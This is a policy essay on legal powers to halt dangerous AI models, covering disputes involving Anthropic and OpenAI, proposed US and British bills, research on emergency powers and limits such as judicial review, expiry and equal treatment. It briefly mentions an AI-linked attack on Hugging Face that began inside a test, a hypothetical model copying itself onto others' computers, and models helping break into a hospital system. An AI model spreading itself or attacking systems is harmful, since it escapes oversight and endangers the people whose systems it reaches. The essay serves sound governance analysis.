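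The government already had people who could have checked Amazon's report, but no rule required officials to ask them before acting, so a bigger testing centre wouldn't have been enough. In the Pentagon case, if Lin is right that officials wanted to punish a critic, a finding that Claude was reliable would have made that harder but wouldn't have stopped them.

### Or would it have made such orders easier to repeat?

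The two court cases suggest that better technical evidence also protects an order from challenge. Lin ruled against the Pentagon partly because it couldn't articulate a reason to expect sabotage. A report from government scientists listing ways Anthropic could tamper with Claude might have supplied one, even if nobody thought the company would use them. The officials' public insults would still have been evidence of their motive. But the Washington court upheld the second designation on weaker technical evidence than such a report, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess the government's experts on national security.

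GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The government did get more involved in testing models and then in approving them, but OpenAI agreed to the limited release more than a month before the framework was ready. The government therefore repeated its intervention without needing a better way to assess models. Fear of what had happened to Anthropic probably did more to secure OpenAI's agreement. Weak evidence had not made officials cautious in June, and keeping them ignorant is unlikely to make them cautious in future.

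In the Fable case, the argument for better testing is stronger than the argument against it. Better testing would have given an official who honestly feared a cyberattack a reason to choose a repair, and an official who wanted to hurt Anthropic could already do so based on a phone call. The classified benchmark that agencies are now building is more dangerous, because a high score could help the government defend an order in court while hardly anyone outside government could check whether a friendlier company's model had scored just as high.

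## Should the law let government stop a dangerous model, and within what limits?

American officials who want to switch off a model currently have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as export control. Members of Congress, a British think tank and Anthropic's chief executive have all proposed giving governments a power designed for this purpose. The fastest version would be an emergency power, a coercive authority that the executive can use quickly and with fewer checks than usual after declaring or finding an emergency. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their strategy because they feared abuse.

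The main reason to let government stop a dangerous model is that its developer may not agree to stop when it matters most. The developer may not believe the model is dangerous, or may hope to fix it before anyone notices. Stopping would also put it behind its rivals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company facing that kind of loss has a strong reason to dispute an official's warning, and if the company is wrong, most of the harm will fall on other people.

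A clear statute might also be safer than improvising with old ones. The June order against Anthropic rested on a private letter, and export law contains no test of how dangerous a model must be before the government can restrict it. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. Companies would then know what officials had to prove, and judges could check whether they had.

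This second argument works only if the new law replaces the old ones. Otherwise, an official who couldn't meet a strict new test would go back to export control. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would prevent this by forbidding any other federal agency or officer to halt a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The clause suits Anthropic, but without something like it, the new law would only give a president another way to stop a model.

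British ministers, by contrast, haven't been using old laws against AI companies. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, reported that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", as Whittaker notes in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The think tank wanted ministers to be able to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency, according to TIME.

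That finding is a little too strong, because the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets British ministers make sweeping temporary regulations when a serious emergency has happened or is about to happen. But these powers are a last resort. No government used them in the Act's first 20 years, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a minister with only a worrying test result would struggle to show that an emergency was about to happen. A new British power would also have limited reach, since it could cut off users in Britain but couldn't switch off a server in California.

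### What the proposals would allow

According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three American bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. A fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic*, 2026). Amodei published a looser outline on 30 November. None of these proposals is law, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final bill should include.

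| Proposal | What would justify stopping a model | Who decides | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | An emergency involving AI, such as a terrorist attack or disruption of critical infrastructure | The British government | Information that companies would have to provide |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The commerce secretary | Independent organisations with a government licence |
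| MONITOR Act | Nothing further, because no model could come out without approval | The new regulator | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act draft | A "serious and immediate danger" for emergency orders; unacceptable danger for blocking a release | The commerce secretary | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that could lead to catastrophic harm | Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials | The company's own incident report, due within 15 days |
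| Amodei's outline | A model that testing shows to be unsafe | The government | Independent testers |
| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Independent evaluators, who must report such a danger within 72 hours |

The MONITOR Act goes furthest, since it would require a licence for each advanced model. Officials could then stop a model by doing nothing, whereas under an emergency power they would have to act, and everyone could see that they had. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler handles this problem well by setting a deadline. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more, but the company could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes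 Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

The draft SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues object that 18 months is too long to wait for protection from AI. The delay also raises a concern about authoritarian risk, because the government could have coercive power more than a year before it has the evaluators whose findings are supposed to guide its use.

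The AI Kill Switch Act shows how easily a law can fail to cover the kind of incident it is meant to stop. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill's power to issue emergency orders would probably not have applied. The bill would fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defied such an order. Fines could reach $500 million in 25 days, which equals the minimum annual revenue for a system to be covered, but the largest developers could afford to defy an order for some time.

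Politicians have said much more about who should be able to stop a model than about how long the order should last or how a company could appeal. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process" under the SAFE AI Act. Under Anthropic's draft bill, officials would need a judge's order before they could suspend anything. This protects companies well, but it could be too slow if a model was copying itself onto other people's computers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that reporters thought the draft's thresholds were high and that it came from a company the law would regulate.

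### Could officials stretch the trigger?

Dwarkesh Patel argued in March 2026 that terms such as "catastrophic risk" are vague enough for a government to use them against a company that disobeys it. If a developer trained its model to refuse to sort through protesters' messages for the police, an official could describe the model as a powerful AI system that resists lawful authority, which sounds very much like a loss of control. This is plausible because the Washington appeals court has already accepted that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude could make it a supply chain risk.

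A numerical definition helps, but only if Congress drafts it carefully. A House discussion draft from June, which later became the FRONTIER Act, used the same thresholds as California's SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) calls this precise, but FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft omitted the state laws' requirement that the harm come from a "single incident". Without that requirement, 10,000 separate hacks costing slightly over $100,000 each would meet the damage threshold. Officials could probably make that case against almost any popular model that is good at programming.

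However well the law defines the harm, officials can't count deaths that haven't happened yet. A numerical threshold sets how large a disaster they must allege, but not how strong their evidence must be.

Rob Wiblin's essay on the Pentagon dispute can be read as a partial reply to Patel, although it was written in response to other critics. Wiblin says that a government that sincerely believed AI companies were building something as dangerous as nuclear weapons would look at the whole industry and ask Congress for legislation, rather than single out the company that had done most to warn it. This gives judges and journalists a fairly practical way to recognise a pretext. A court that recognises an abuse can stop it, although Patel could rightly answer that recognition alone doesn't.

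Wiblin also discusses the blogger Ben Thompson, who thinks a state will inevitably try to destroy a company that builds something so powerful and refuses to submit. Wiblin replies that an action can be predictable without being acceptable. If Thompson's prediction is right, though, it weakens Patel's case against legislating. A government that determined would use whatever laws it already had, so not passing a new one would give the company little protection.

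Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei's November essay devotes pages to making AI behave well and none to the officials who would control the kill switch. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had already asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" alongside a power to block models, but someone still has to design those measures.

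Congress could start by limiting who can change the trigger. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the AI systems the bill covers, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The law could also list forbidden reasons for an order. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act similarly bars ministers from using emergency regulations to ban strikes. An AI law could bar orders based on a model's political opinions or on a company's refusal to sign a contract. Officials could still lie about their reasons, but emails revealing a forbidden one would be enough to defeat the order.

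### Do emergency powers damage democracies?

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline during a state of emergency. For example, if the yearly risk of decline were normally 4% (an invented figure), it would be 7% during an emergency.

That is a large difference, but the emergency powers may not have caused all of it. Governments declare emergencies during wars, uprisings and economic collapse, which can damage a democracy whatever the law allows. Leaders who already mean to weaken the courts may also be the most eager to declare an emergency, and without emergency powers they might have found another method. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but not eliminate them, because countries don't declare emergencies at random.

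In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt used natural disasters to study emergency provisions, which about nine in ten constitutions contain. Politicians don't choose when an earthquake happens, so studying disasters removes some of the selection problem. After accounting for the severity of each disaster, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died where these provisions gave the executive more advantages. The effect was worse where leaders could declare an emergency more easily.

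They had expected emergency powers to save lives. The explanation they find most plausible is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. But countries don't adopt constitutions at random, and a state that is bad at disaster relief may be more inclined to give its president special powers. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a leader with more power will at least protect people better.

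Neither study covered anything as narrow as an order to withdraw a product. A general state of emergency may let a government detain people without trial or ban public meetings. A law that only let officials suspend an AI model for a few days would allow neither, so the 75% figure should not be applied to it. But the warning about powers that are valuable to a leader and easy to invoke still applies.

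The evidence therefore favours a narrow power over a broad one. In the United States, a narrow power also seems better than none, as long as the law stops officials from using older powers instead, because they have already shown that they will use broad ones. The case for a new power is weaker in Britain, where ministers haven't improvised in this way. There it depends on the chance that a developer will refuse to stop a dangerous model that British officials are able to reach.

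### How much would each limit achieve?

Requiring officials to publish their technical findings would make the most careless orders hard to issue. An order should come with a public summary of what the model did, how often, and whether other available models can do the same. A judge and the relevant committees of Congress should receive the full version, including anything that would help an attacker. The comparison with other models is especially important because a true report about one model can be misleading by itself. In June, a comparison would have shown that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable.

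In practice, government agencies tend to disclose little. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that agencies were facing a lawsuit in September over how little they had revealed about their testing of frontier models. The findings used to justify an order should also come from testers who work for neither the company nor the president's staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write rules for companies' own risk reports that a developer such as xAI or Meta couldn't game. If he is right, a law that made officials rely on those reports would let a careless company block a justified order.

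Court review has to be fast to be useful. Anthropic waited about three weeks for its first ruling against the Pentagon, and Fable was back on sale in less time than that. The law could let an order take effect at once but cancel it after 72 hours unless a judge had confirmed it. American courts already do something similar in private disputes. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days. Having a judge review the order afterwards seems better than requiring approval first, as Anthropic's draft does, because officials could still act within minutes against a model that was spreading.

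Judges may not examine the government's evidence closely in a quick hearing, because they often defer to the executive on national security and few could evaluate a test of a model's hacking ability over a weekend. The court should therefore have its own technical adviser, and the government should have to prove its case. If the company had to prove that its model was safe, it would nearly always lose, since nobody can prove that about any frontier model.

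Automatic expiry prevents an order from staying in force just because officials never lift it. British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and renewal is easy. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 40 years later. The law should therefore also bar officials from issuing a second order on the same evidence.

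Emergency orders should also be shorter for AI than for most emergencies. If six weeks is a very substantial delay in this industry, a company could lose much of its lead under a 30-day order, even if a court later found that it had done nothing wrong. Fourteen days would usually be enough for the developer to attempt a repair and for testers to check it.

After that, the legislature should have to vote for any extension. If an order instead continued until the US Congress voted to end it, the president could veto the resolution, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down laws that let Congress cancel executive decisions without the president's signature. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed the resolution. A president could not use a veto to prolong an AI order that lapsed unless Congress passed a law to extend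 it.

Congress is slow, so a justified order might lapse while the danger remained. That is a real drawback, but 14 days is long enough for an urgent vote, and a court could still order a company to fix a proven hazard. Legislative renewal works best when the president's opponents control at least one chamber, as they will in the United States from January 2027. It would be a weaker check in Britain, where the government usually has a majority in the House of Commons.

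Equal treatment means that an order should cover every model that reaches the same measured level of danger, whoever makes it. This turns Wiblin's observation about sincere governments into a legal duty. It would discourage vindictive orders, because a president who wanted to punish one company would also have to disrupt its rivals and all their customers. Officials might get round this by setting the threshold so that only one company's model reached it. An order also can't remove models whose weights are already public, so it might remove every American model of a certain ability while a Chinese one remained available. Officials should have to explain why such an order would still make people safer.

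### One order, tested against the limits

Suppose Congress has passed a law with all five limits and has barred agencies from using older laws to halt a model. On a Friday evening three weeks before an election, the commerce secretary orders a company to withdraw its most popular model. A government tester has found, correctly, that the model helped break into a copy of a hospital's computer system. But the company has also just refused to help the police sort through protesters' messages, and the president is furious.

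The model goes offline that night, and the department publishes a summary of the test. The order will lapse on Monday evening unless a judge confirms it by then. The company's lawyers run the same test on two rival models, which also get into the hospital system. At the hearing, they ask why the secretary left those models alone. If the secretary has no good answer, the judge refuses to confirm the order, and the model comes back online after three days. If the model is much more dangerous than its rivals, the order can continue for up to 14 days while the company works on a fix.

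| Abuse | What the limits do | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a danger | Outsiders can repeat the published test, and a judge can reject it | Mostly not |
| Using a real flaw that rivals share | Officials must act against every similar model or none | Mostly not, if someone tests the rivals |
| Keeping the model offline until the election | The order needs a judge after three days and Congress after 14 | Only a short outage does |
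| Looking harder for flaws in a critic's models | Each published finding may be accurate | Largely |
| Threatening an order to get a favour | There is no order to publish or review | Yes |
| Punishing the company through lost contracts | The ban on older laws covers halting a model, not refusing to buy it | Yes |
| Ignoring a friendly company's dangerous model | The limits apply only when officials act | Yes |

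Losing a popular model for even three days could do damage. Just before an election, it might silence a campaign that relied on the model, and some customers would leave for good. Compensating companies that win in court would help them, though taxpayers would pay for it rather than the president. Requiring the secretary to sign a statement of reasons under oath would put the secretary at personal risk, since lying in it would be a crime.

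A more serious gap is that officials can threaten companies without issuing an order. After June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and courts had nothing to review. A strong stopping power would make companies more likely to comply with such requests, even if officials never used it. The law could require companies to disclose, within a few days, any government request to delay or withdraw a model, and could treat a request that lasted longer than 72 hours as an order. Some companies would still hide requests in the hope of better treatment, so their employees should be able to report them too.

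The Commerce Department's testing centre could test every frontier developer's models on a fixed schedule with the same methods, to stop officials from examining their critics' models more closely than others. Officials could still act on a tip, but the schedule would show whether they had looked for the same problem at other developers.

None of these rules helps when a president protects a friend's dangerous model, because only the commerce secretary can start the process. Congress could let others go to the judge, including the independent evaluators and state attorneys general, and hold them to the same standard of evidence as the secretary. States can also use their own laws, as California is doing by asking a court to make OpenAI's testing safer. In his November essay, Amodei says that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states can add to, but Anthropic's draft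 bill would override some state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Amodei's approach is better here, because a state that still receives its own reports can act when the president's appointees prefer not to.
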